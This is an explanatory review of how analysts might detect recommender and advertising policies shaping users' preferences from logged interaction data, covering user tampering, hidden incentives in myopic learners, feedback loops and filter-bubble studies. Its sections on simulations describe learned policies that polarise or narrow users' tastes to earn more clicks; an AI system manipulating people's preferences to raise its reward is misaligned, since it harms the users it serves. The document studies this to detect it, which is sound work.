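# Detecting preference shaping by recommender and advertising policies from logged interaction data

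## What a ranking policy logs, and what it means to shape a preference

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Video feeds, news apps, online shops and music services use recommender systems, and advertising systems do the same for ads. A system's policy is the rule that determines which items it displays, given what it holds about a user. Platforms record what their policies display and how people respond, then use these records to train the next version.

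What people see can also change what they later want. A policy trained on clicks might therefore get more of them either by finding what its users already like or by shifting their tastes toward things they will click on more. Both appear as a rising click rate. The question here is whether logs of past recommendations and responses can distinguish the two, and so show that a policy changed its users' preferences and then benefited from the change.

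### One user, four rows

An app offers a hypothetical user, Ines, one video thumbnail at a time and records each offer as a row in its log.

| Round | Known before the choice | Video offered | Propensity | Click | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Age 34, phone, evening; mostly football clicks so far | Football | 0.70 | Yes | 41 s |
| 2, Monday | The same, plus the latest football click | Celebrity news | 0.10 | No | 0 s |
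| 3, Wednesday | The same, plus the ignored celebrity clip | Celebrity news | 0.10 | Yes | 15 s |
| 4, Friday | The same, plus the celebrity click | Celebrity news | 0.35 | Yes | 52 s |

The propensity column records the probability that the policy gave to the item it displayed. On Monday the policy gave football a probability of 0.70, cooking 0.20 and celebrity news 0.10, then drew one of them at random with those probabilities. A policy that always displays its top-scoring item gives that item a propensity of 1 and every other item 0, so the log holds no information about how Ines would have responded to anything else.

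Even with random draws, the log lacks most of what we would like to know. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes the standard record as the context, the chosen action, its propensity and the reward that followed. The reward of every other action is missing, so we can't tell from the log whether Ines would have clicked a football clip in round 2.

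Real logs often contain less than this table. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of more than 40 billion rows covering 10 million users of a Russian short-video service over six months. Each row records the user and video identifiers, whether the video came up in the feed or in search, the device, the watch time, and responses such as likes, shares and opened comments, but not the propensity or the video's position in the list. The dataset also keeps only one row for each pair of user and video, with the details of the first encounter and the total watch time across all viewings. Researchers therefore can't test whether a person responds differently to the same video a month later, and have to use similar videos instead.

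The log that Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* has the opposite gap. It includes the propensity, which is the probability of displaying each item at each position. But the published version has no user identifiers, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *KuaiRand*, so an analyst cannot follow one shopper over time. The other log tracks users but lacks propensities, and a study of changing preferences needs both.

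A preference is a person's disposition to choose or value an item when someone offers it, and logs do not record this directly. Kuaishou, the Chinese video app behind the KuaiRand data, has a two-column page where users click a thumbnail to open a video, so the click is informative. In its single-column feed, videos start automatically, so watch time has to substitute for the click. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these. Whether an item was displayed at all can also be uncertain. The recommendation records in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, are ranked lists that the platform generated for each user and day. They show that an article was available, but not whether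 it appeared on the reader's screen.

### Policies, bandits and longer horizons

Saito and colleagues write a policy as a function π, where π(a | x) is the probability of displaying item a to a user with context x. The logging policy is the one that was running when the platform recorded the data. The target policy is the one whose effects an analyst wants to know, and it may never have run. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's performance from the logging policy's data.

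Such estimates rest on a contextual bandit model, in which each choice affects only the immediate response. The system observes a context, displays an item, and records whether the user clicks, then treats the next context as unaffected by that choice. Ines's past clicks may be part of the context on Friday, but the model leaves out how Wednesday's recommendation changed her preferences. An analyst who adopts it has in effect assumed that recommendations do not shape preferences.

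Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It trains a policy to maximise total reward over many steps, and allows earlier choices to affect later states, including the user's tastes. A policy is myopic if it is trained only for the next response, and has a long horizon if it is trained for reward summed over time. These terms describe what the designer optimised, which may not match how real users behave. A myopic policy can still change people's tastes, even though its training ignored any later payoff.

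### The question in two parts

The shaping question is whether the policy's past choices changed how the user responds to the same item, offered in the same way. The exploitation question is whether the policy then earned reward it could not have earned without that change.

A made-up example shows how a policy can shape a preference without being able to exploit the shift. Suppose Ines clicks 20 in 100 football clips and 5 in 100 celebrity clips. A policy shows her 30 celebrity clips in a row and gets about 4.5 fewer clicks than it would have from football. If she then clicks celebrity clips at a rate of 30 in 100, the policy can exploit the shift by showing her more of them. It gets 10 more clicks per 100 clips than football gave it before, and makes up the lost clicks after 45 further clips. If her celebrity rate had risen only to 15 in 100, the policy would still have shaped her taste,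 but it would have nothing to exploit because football would still get more clicks.

So shaping can occur without exploitation, and exploitation cannot occur without shaping. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, give an identity that makes the dependence exact. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a new one, and D(φ) and D(θ) the distributions of behaviour that arise under each. Risk is average loss, so lower is better. The loss of the new model once it is running is

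Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket measures how well the new model suits people as they are, and improving it is what the authors call learning. The bracket measures how much the loss changes because people's behaviour changed, and lowering the loss that way is steering. If behaviour does not change, D(θ) equals D(φ) and the bracket is zero. *Performative Power* (2022) draws the same distinction for firms, mainly with predictive accuracy as the objective, and notes that it also applies to other objectives.

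Steering includes more than preference shaping, however. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video that people watch more because the platform, expecting them to like it, displays it prominently. This effect belongs in the bracket, but it doesn't require anyone's taste to change.

### Why a click rate rises

Ines ignored celebrity news on Monday and clicked it on Wednesday and Friday. If a million users showed the same pattern, there would be at least five competing explanations.

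*The system learned an existing taste.* On ZOZOTOWN, a policy that displayed items at random got clicks on 0.35 per cent of impressions, and a learning policy that favoured items with promising click records got 0.50 per cent. The shop picked one of the two policies at random for each impression, so both served the same shoppers with the same tastes. The gap came from the choice of items and could have arisen without any change in preferences.

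*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a harder case. A short-video platform ran a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, and it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the old policy had shown some users too little celebrity content for its data to show that they liked it, and that the campaign produced the missing data, which led the updated policy to recommend more of the same. A shaped taste would be expected to produce the same pattern, with engagement rising after exposure and staying high once the exposure ends.

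Random assignment establishes that the campaign caused the increase. The paper's claim that users already had the appetite is a plausible interpretation, based on changes in the mix of content shown, patterns in conversion rates, and differences between users by their earlier exposure. But an appetite created by the clips would also have generated new data and a new policy, so the headline figures alone cannot rule out that explanation.

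The case in between, where the user discovers what she likes, is awkward to classify. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) starts from the observation that people often need experience to find out what they value. Someone who tries a kind of video for the first time and enjoys it responds differently afterwards, because of what the policy showed her. Under the behavioural definition of preference, this is shaping, even if she would say she had only learned something about herself. When only the system learns what she likes, her response to an offered clip stays the same.

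*The preference changed on its own.* Trattner imagines a reader whose friend is awaiting tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the reader opens everything about the illness, then loses interest when the results are reassuring. The policy caused neither change, although recommendations and clicks on the illness would rise together in the log as the system adapted to the reader's interest.

*The item became more visible.* A clip gets more clicks at the top of the page than further down, and a larger thumbnail may also increase clicks. If the policy moved celebrity news up the page between Monday and Friday, the click rate for celebrity news could rise without any change in disposition. A log without positions, such as VK-LSVD, gives no way to check this.

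*The audience changed.* Suppose 100 casual users click celebrity clips at a rate of 10 per cent and 100 fans at 40 per cent, so the overall rate is 25 per cent. If half the casual users leave the app, the overall rate rises to 30 per cent even though no individual's rate has changed. Following the same individuals over time rules out this explanation, but this can't be done if the log lacks user identifiers.

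*The policy shaped the user's taste.* This explanation remains if the others fail, though several may hold at once. In the same week, a policy can find an existing interest, rank matching items higher and strengthen the interest.

Tastes also weaken. Satiation is a fall in enjoyment with repetition, as when a restaurant is recommended too often, and sensitization is a rise. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which paid online participants read comics from five series and rated each strip from 1 to 9. Two groups saw each series the same number of times but in a different order. For one series, the mean rating differed between the groups by 0.57 points (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.84) within a session of under half an hour, a difference due to the order of the recommendations. These are stated ratings collected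 over minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the following week. They do undermine the assumption that preferences are fixed. They also suggest caution in interpreting flat click rates, because a policy may be strengthening a taste while repetition weakens it, leaving the click rate almost unchanged.

### Changed compared with what?

To say that a policy changed Ines's taste means that her taste would have developed differently without that policy. An analyst can't observe that alternative, so they must compare groups of similar users or rely on a model. Either way, they must choose what to compare the policy with.

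The choice of baseline affects the size of the measured shift. Suppose a user's click rate on celebrity clips rises from 5 to 30 per cent under the present policy, and would have risen to 12 per cent under an older policy and to 10 per cent under random recommendations. The shift is then 25 points against her initial rate, 18 against the older policy and 20 against random recommendations. The comparison with her initial rate attributes to the policy every change that would have happened anyway. The comparison with the older policy isolates the effect of the switch, but does not show whether both policies push her preferences in the same direction.

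The ideal baseline in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is a user with direct access to all content and the ability to process it. No such user exists, so the paper uses random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A random feed has its own effects, because whatever the catalogue holds most of will dominate it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) leaves the choice of reference policy open, though it suggests minimal intervention in some contexts. It proposes limits on how far and how fast preferences under a candidate policy may diverge from those under the reference policy.

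### Influence, manipulation and harm

Every policy that people use influences them to some extent, so finding that a policy shapes preferences does not by itself show wrongdoing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation along four axes: whether the system had an incentive to influence people, whether it acted with something like intent, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. On the paper's account, manipulation probably requires that the person be at least partly unaware of the influence.

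They rightly reject the proposal to call any significant change of preference manipulation. Under that rule, a news feed that keeps its readers informed would count as manipulation, and so would software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. Manipulation also does not always do clear harm. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly raises registrations by relying on people's inertia, and many would call the result good, though others object to bypassing deliberation. A log of clicks can provide evidence about influence and reward, but the analyst would have to ask Ines whether she knew what was happening and whether it left her worse off.

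Whether a person endorses a change in their preferences might depend on when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now wants never to see it, but after converting he would always want to see it. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows the content and earns 100 each time afterwards, so converting him yields a net gain over any horizon longer than two steps. The system is exploiting a preference shift, which seems objectionable. Yet Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. The rewards could be identical for a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the rest.

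## Why a policy trained on clicks can learn to change tastes

In the made-up example above, the policy lost clicks while it showed Ines 30 celebrity clips in a row, then made up the loss over the next 45. A myopic policy's objective does not favor that trade, because football is more likely to get a click each of those 30 times. Training for total clicks favors it if Ines is expected to see more than 75 clips in all.

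Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A click one step away is worth γ times a click now, a click two steps away γ² times, and so on. During the run of celebrity clips the policy loses 0.15 clicks per clip, and afterwards it gains 0.10. If Ines never leaves the app, converting her pays when

0.10 γ³⁰ > 0.15 (1 − γ³⁰),

which holds for γ above about 0.983. At γ = 0.9 the best policy sticks to football, and at γ = 0.99 it converts her. An engineer might raise γ for a good reason, such as making the feed less dependent on clickbait, and change which policy is best without having thought about anyone's tastes.

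The algorithm can learn to change users' tastes without a concept of taste. Early in training it shows items more or less at random, so some users happen to get a run of celebrity clips. If those users later click more, training raises the probability of the earlier recommendations.

Metrics other than clicks can also give a policy an incentive to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can also improve its score by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance, and revealed to a particular learner when that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden. A designer who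 makes a policy myopic is trying to hide an incentive that remains present.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) formalize the argument in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. The state is the information the system has about a user, mainly recent recommendations and the user's responses to them. An action is a recommendation. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the outcome, such as 1 for a click. The model also includes a discount factor.

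Their example of what this leaves out concerns two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics. Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system holds identical states for both, yet Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θ for the opinions and interests that the state misses. They then draw the whole problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are decisions, states of the world and rewards, and whose arrows mark what can affect what. A recommendation A can lead to a reward R along two sorts of path:

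- A(t) → S(t+1) → R(t)
- A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1)

On the upper path, the policy earns a click by offering something the user already wants. On the lower path, its decision affects the user's opinions, θ, which in turn affect the reward. The policy therefore has an instrumental control incentive over θ, a term from the literature on these diagrams meaning that changing θ is a possible way of changing the reward. The diagram doesn't show whether any available change would raise the reward, and the arrow from A to θ is an assumption.

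Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if some change in θ would raise the expected reward. They say an algorithm "exploits" it if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition works well in a simulator, where a programmer can switch the effect off and train again, but no platform can do that with its users.

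The definition is also broader than exploitation as used here, which requires the policy to earn later reward that it could not have earned without the shift in tastes. Under the definition, a music service that learned to stop playing a favourite song for a while so that listeners wouldn't tire of it would be exploiting user tampering, because it would have no reason to do this if tastes were fixed.

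Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding the policy for satisfying the tastes users had at the start, adapting a remedy for a related problem in which a system corrupts its own reward function. The reward would depend on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, so the policy would gain nothing by changing them. But if a user then became interested in politics for her own reasons, the policy would keep choosing items to suit her old tastes. Updating the model requires separating the changes the policy caused from those that would have happened anyway, and analysts of logged data face the same problem. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tackle it with a simulation and a learned model of users.

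### What the simulated recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a small political news recommender to see whether a standard algorithm would find the path through θ. It makes 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. There are five kinds of user, with these starting probabilities of clicking an item from each source:

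| Simulated user | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender's state does not include these numbers. It consists of six counts, the number of items shown and the number clicked from each source. Whenever a left-wing user is shown a right-wing item, the user's probability of clicking left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor with a mean above 1, and the resulting probability is capped at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users with the sides reversed, and the centrist user's probabilities never change.

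The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the best estimate in the next state. The estimates for earlier recommendations therefore come to include the later clicks they made possible. γ was 0.999, so a click at the end of an episode counted about 97 per cent as much as one at the start.

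Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it recommended left-wing and centrist items for roughly the first quarter of an episode, which identified the user. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse, and the centrist got recommendations that matched their existing tastes. This contrast is the best evidence that the policy was using its effect on preferences, because the centrist was the only user whose preferences could not be changed by right-wing or left-wing items.

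A rough calculation shows how the middle phase can increase total clicks. Showing eight right-wing items to the strong left user loses about 2.4 clicks, because each has a 0.10 chance of a click, compared with 0.40 for a left-wing item. The policy recovers that loss over the remaining 15 recommendations if the probability of a left-wing click rises from 0.40 to 0.56, which requires each right-wing item to multiply it by only about 1.04. If the probability reached its ceiling of 0.75, the policy would gain 5.25 clicks, before subtracting the 2.4 lost. The paper doesn't state the actual mean of this multiplier, so we can't tell how strong an effect the algorithm needed.

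The same three phases appeared for users who were not in the training set, including an "extremely left" user with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, and they reappeared each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. They chose basic Q-learning over the deep-learning version that industry prefers because the basic version provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee assumes the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but the six counts that make up the state here leave some of it out. The repeated retraining is therefore more convincing support than the guarantee.

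A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the algorithm learned to polarise people when a milder policy would have done about as well. The crude policy also influences users, because about a third of its random items come from the opposing side. Two policies can get nearly the same number of clicks while affecting users very differently, so a comparison of totals could miss the tampering. The order of the recommendations did stand out, with a run of unpopular items before the switch.

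### When a myopic learner still acts on the incentive

Setting γ to 0 ought to remove the danger, since the algorithm then gives no weight to later clicks. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a deliberately tiny environment, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
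|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point next round, much as the celebrity clips lost clicks at first and gained them later. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should defect, which is the desired behaviour in this test. The agent can't observe its last move, just as a recommender can't observe a user's taste.

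A simple learner with γ = 0, trained with the REINFORCE algorithm (which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them), almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and the reward was unchanged, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Learners that had cooperated were receiving higher rewards as a result when the procedure compared scores, so it copied them.

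A longer evaluation window explains part of this. When REINFORCE replaced population-based training in the outer loop, agents cooperated only if the window covered more than one round. But population-based training produced cooperation even with a one-round window. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so cooperation is correlated with good scores.

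Ordinary Q-learning can fail through the same correlation, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0 and a random move one time in ten, the agent kept cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so its estimates come mostly from long stretches of cooperation, worth 0 a round, and long stretches of defection, worth −0.5, which makes cooperating look better. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

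A platform that trains only for the next click may still select a policy that changes users' tastes. Companies commonly test several versions of a model on separate groups of users and keep the one that performs best, which resembles population-based training done by hand. If the test runs long enough for each version's influence on its own users to affect its score, the company may select the version whose influence raised its score the most.

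Krueger and colleagues then tested a toy news recommender. Showing one type of user an article on a topic always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate and made both the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Greater accuracy alone might cause larger shifts, so the paper also compares systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller shifts below it.

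In most runs, one type of user dominated after a few hundred steps, so much of the apparent success came from a change in the audience.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it has made. In most settings of the small game, it reduced cooperation to near the level of the plain learner, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and a one-round window. Context swapping didn't work well in the news recommender.

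### Narrowing tastes without a long horizon

The learners discussed so far are all rewarded in some way for influence, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) show in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that tastes can become extreme without such a reward. In their simulation, a user has an interest μ in each item and clicks it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−μ). When the system shows an item, a click changes μ by δ and a non-click changes it by −δ, so the expected change is δ(2p − 1). If δ is positive, the user's interest in the item tends to rise when p is above 1/2 and fall when p is below 1/2.

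Jiang and colleagues call the process strongly degenerate if the distance between current and initial interests grows without limit. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens to an item shown indefinitely if each change is bounded and interest tends to keep rising once it is high and keep falling once it is low. Interest doesn't have to grow far for clicks to become almost certain, since a μ of 5 already means a click 99 times in 100. At the largest δ in the simulation, 0.01, an item that starts with a 73 per cent chance of a click would need roughly 500 showings to reach that level.

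The simulation compared five recommenders, each of which chose five of 100 items to show at each of 5,000 steps. One picked items at random. An "oracle" had exact access to the user's current interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. Two were standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which mostly show items with good click records while still sometimes showing uncertain ones. An "optimal oracle" ranked items by δ, so it showed those whose appeal would grow fastest, which maximises clicks in the long run.

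Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The optimal oracle changed interests fastest by a wide margin, followed by the ordinary oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random selection. Planning ahead made the drift much faster, but it wasn't needed to start it, since the ordinary oracle is myopic, with perfect information, and still narrowed the user's tastes. Narrowed tastes are therefore evidence of shaping but don't establish exploitation.

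In this model, random recommendations also moved interests, but slowly, so a random baseline would still show some drift. Adding a little noise to the oracle's rankings sped up the drift by uncovering items with a larger δ, and only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items, so that no item was repeated indefinitely. When the catalogue grew in proportion to the square root of time, interests stopped drifting without limit under random selection and nearly did so under UCB. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and interests did not stabilise under either oracle at any growth rate tried.

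### When exposure builds a taste and then wears it out

Satiation is an exception to the idea that clicks lead to further interest. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes his model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which enjoyment follows an inverted U. A listener learns to appreciate a style through the first encounters with it, but past some point further exposure makes it stale.

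Engagement is then hard to interpret because it reflects both the quality of the music and the listener's familiarity with it. A listener may rarely click on a style because they have heard too little of it, in which case more exposure would increase their interest, or because they have heard too much, in which case more exposure would put them off further.

Knight identifies two ways for a platform to go wrong. One is to judge its recommendations over too short a period, which can happen even if the platform understands familiarity perfectly. Tests usually last weeks or months, he argues, while a taste for a genre can take years to form, so the platform drops unfamiliar music before listeners have had time to develop a taste for it. For example, he says that a recommender tested on disco and funk listeners in 1978 would have dropped early hip-hop.

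Alternatively, the platform may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlook its own effect on it. It then reaches what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform promotes a song heavily, predicts that listeners will soon tire of it, and is right, because its own promotion tires them. Its predictions can be arbitrarily accurate as long as it doesn't change its behaviour. A model that assumes fixed tastes might therefore pass every test of predictive accuracy on a platform's own logs and still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy.

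Knight also finds that moderate prediction errors can make listeners better off in the long run, because they hear overplayed music less often and unfamiliar music more often. Too much error harms listeners because the recommendations no longer reflect what they like. The harm in his model comes partly from the platform's failure to develop some tastes, which would not show up in a search for unwanted preference shifts. The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on the inverted U and on how slowly tastes move along it.

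### Users built to be influenced

All of these models depend on built-in assumptions about how users change. Jiang and colleagues assumed that clicks reinforce interest. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift in their news recommender occurs by construction, and they measured how much a change of training method adds to it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is the one most closely based on data about people. They took its polarisation rule from research in which exposure to opposing political views could increase polarisation, but they say the rule greatly simplifies those findings. To turn the effect into a multiplier on the next click, they also had to assume how large it is, how soon it appears and whether it lasts. In their simulation, the effect is immediate and never fades, and friends, elections and rival apps do not change users' views during the 30 recommendations.

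These simulations establish that ordinary algorithms can find and use an influence on preferences when one exists, without being programmed to look for it, but they cannot establish that real users respond as the simulated ones do. If a right-wing item left the strong left user's tastes unchanged, the eight-item detour would lose 2.4 clicks with no later gain, and training on such users would not favor it.

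## What trends in ordinary interaction logs can show

Suppose half the users of a video app click 80 per cent of the sport clips they see, and the other half click 10 per cent. While the app shows sport equally to both halves, sport clips have a click rate of 45 per cent. The system then identifies the fans and shows them 90 per cent of the sport clips. The click rate rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10, or 73 per cent, though nobody's taste has changed.

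Calculating a separate rate for each person avoids this mistake, but the same thing can happen within one person's record, because "sport" covers many kinds of clip. A fan might click half the clips about her own team and a tenth of other sport clips. If a fifth of the sport clips she is shown feature her team, she clicks 18 per cent of all the sport clips. If the system raises that share to four fifths, she clicks 42 per cent. Her click rate for sport has more than doubled, although she is no more likely to click any given clip than before.

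Several studies nevertheless try to detect influence directly from recorded behaviour, with no randomisation and no correction for why users saw what they saw.

### Narrower viewing on MovieLens

MovieLens is a non-commercial site, run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, that recommends films to users based on their ratings. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) used its records to test whether recommenders gradually confine people to similar content.

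Nguyen (2014) describes the method in a blog post. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings because MovieLens suggests those films to learn about new users. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, partly because newcomers may be rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and measured how similar the films in each block were, using a dataset that describes films by user-written tags. They put users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks in a "following" group, and users who never took any in an "ignoring" group.

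Both groups rated a narrower range of films at the end of their histories than at the beginning, but the followers' range narrowed less. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) describes the overall decrease in diversity as statistically significant but small. Nguyen concludes that preferences seem to narrow naturally as they develop, and that recommenders can help slow this narrowing.

The slower narrowing among followers is evidence against the claim that following recommendations always narrows what people watch. It is weaker evidence that recommendations helped, because users sorted themselves into the two groups, and those who follow recommendations may be more curious to begin with. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, also object that the comparison leaves out users who follow recommendations only sometimes.

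Theory offers some support for the idea that people's choices narrow on their own. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulate users who choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. In the simulation, recommendations make each user's choices more varied but make different users' choices more alike. An analyst who measured only the variety within each user's choices would miss the second effect.

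*Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity* (2018) adapts the MovieLens method to users who choose with little outside influence. It links viewing across several genres to increasing diversity, so narrowing may not be every user's default.

The result was different for online shopping. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) also compares followers with ignorers, and reports a tiny drop in the diversity of the items recommended to followers. The drop among ignorers was not statistically significant (p = 0.67). This doesn't establish a difference between the groups, because two similar drops can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The paper suggests that film sites can keep their lists varied by adding niche films.

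Recommendation lists can narrow because the system has learned more about a user. What the user watches can also narrow without any change in preference. Someone who has already rated the famous thrillers and comedies has only the less famous ones left, and may look for those only in a favourite genre.

### Subtracting the recommender from the ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover what users would have rated without a recommender, using a single snapshot of the ratings and no dates. They treat the ratings as a table R, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and write

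R_obs = R_true + R_recom.

The observed table is the sum of ratings from users' own tastes and ratings the recommender caused. Many splits add up to the same table, so the method needs strong assumptions about how the recommender works.

Sinha and colleagues assume that the system predicts a user's missing ratings from that user's ratings of similar items, and that some predictions become real ratings when the user follows the recommendation and agrees with it. They say that finding out which predictions did so would require interviews, so they replace the unknown pattern with a constant probability α. They also assume that the recommender leaves each user's average rating roughly unchanged, and that each further round of feedback has a smaller effect than the last.

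With these assumptions the problem has an exact solution. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into separate patterns, such as a liking for horror films that many users share, and gives each pattern a strength. If a pattern's true strength is s, its observed strength is

s / (1 − αs²).

The method solves this for s. With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.5 becomes 0.41, and one of 2 becomes 0.78. The correction therefore shrinks the strongest shared patterns most, on the assumption that feedback has inflated them most.

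Sinha and colleagues then compare the corrected ratings with the observed ones and calculate the fraction of ratings that show signs of the recommender's influence.

| Data | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester jokes, no recommender (two datasets) | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| MusicLab songs, download counts hidden | 0.11 |
| MusicLab songs, download counts visible | 0.15 |
| Fine Foods | 0.12 |
| RateBeer | 0.15 |
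| Wine ratings | 0.16 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.22 |
| Netflix | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (three datasets of increasing size) | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

The joke datasets score lowest and the film sites highest, as one would hope. The two MusicLab conditions are a useful check because visible download counts create feedback between listeners. But the beer and wine scores surprised the researchers, who conjecture that drinkers respond in similar ways to features such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content. If so, shared taste can raise the score even without a recommender, so the score can't be taken literally as the fraction of ratings that a recommender influenced.

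The choice of α, the strength of the feedback, adds to the doubt. Sinha and colleagues set it to 1 for every real dataset, including the jokes dataset, because that value separates observed and corrected ratings most clearly. α is therefore an input to the method. In their simulation of 1,000 users and 100 items, the method identified recommended items well, but the simulated recommender was much like the one the method assumes.

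The method can't detect preference shaping because its model assumes that shaping doesn't happen. R_true stays the same through every round of feedback, so a recommender adds ratings to the table without changing what anyone likes. The method might still help an analyst find ratings that users would not have given without a recommendation.

### How hard it is to leave a category

Rakova and Chowdhury take a different approach and ask how much effort users must make before a system recognises that their tastes have changed. They call their measure the barrier to exit. For each period t and category i, they calculate a score

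c(i, t) = Σ m × r,

which adds up the user's ratings r, each weighted by m, the film's relevance to the category. They set an upper and a lower threshold two standard deviations above and below the recent average. A user whose score moves from above the upper threshold to below the lower one has left the category, and the barrier is the sum of the scores along the way.

Suppose Ines's scores for science fiction run 20, 9, 8, 7, 1, and only the first and last fall outside the thresholds. Her barrier is the sum of the scores in between, which is 24. If she had lost interest faster, with scores of 20, 9, 1, it would have been 9. The formula doesn't include what the system recommended, so a user whose interest fades slowly on its own gets the same number as one whose feed keeps offering science fiction after she has tired of it. MovieLens doesn't publish its recommendation lists, so Rakova and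 Chowdhury could not include them. They demonstrate the measure on one user and acknowledge that a full analysis would require playing out counterfactual worlds.

Rystrøm applied the measure to about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, modelling the logarithm of the barrier as a function of the year and the number of ratings the user gave during the exit, with a separate baseline for each user and category. The barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over 20 years.

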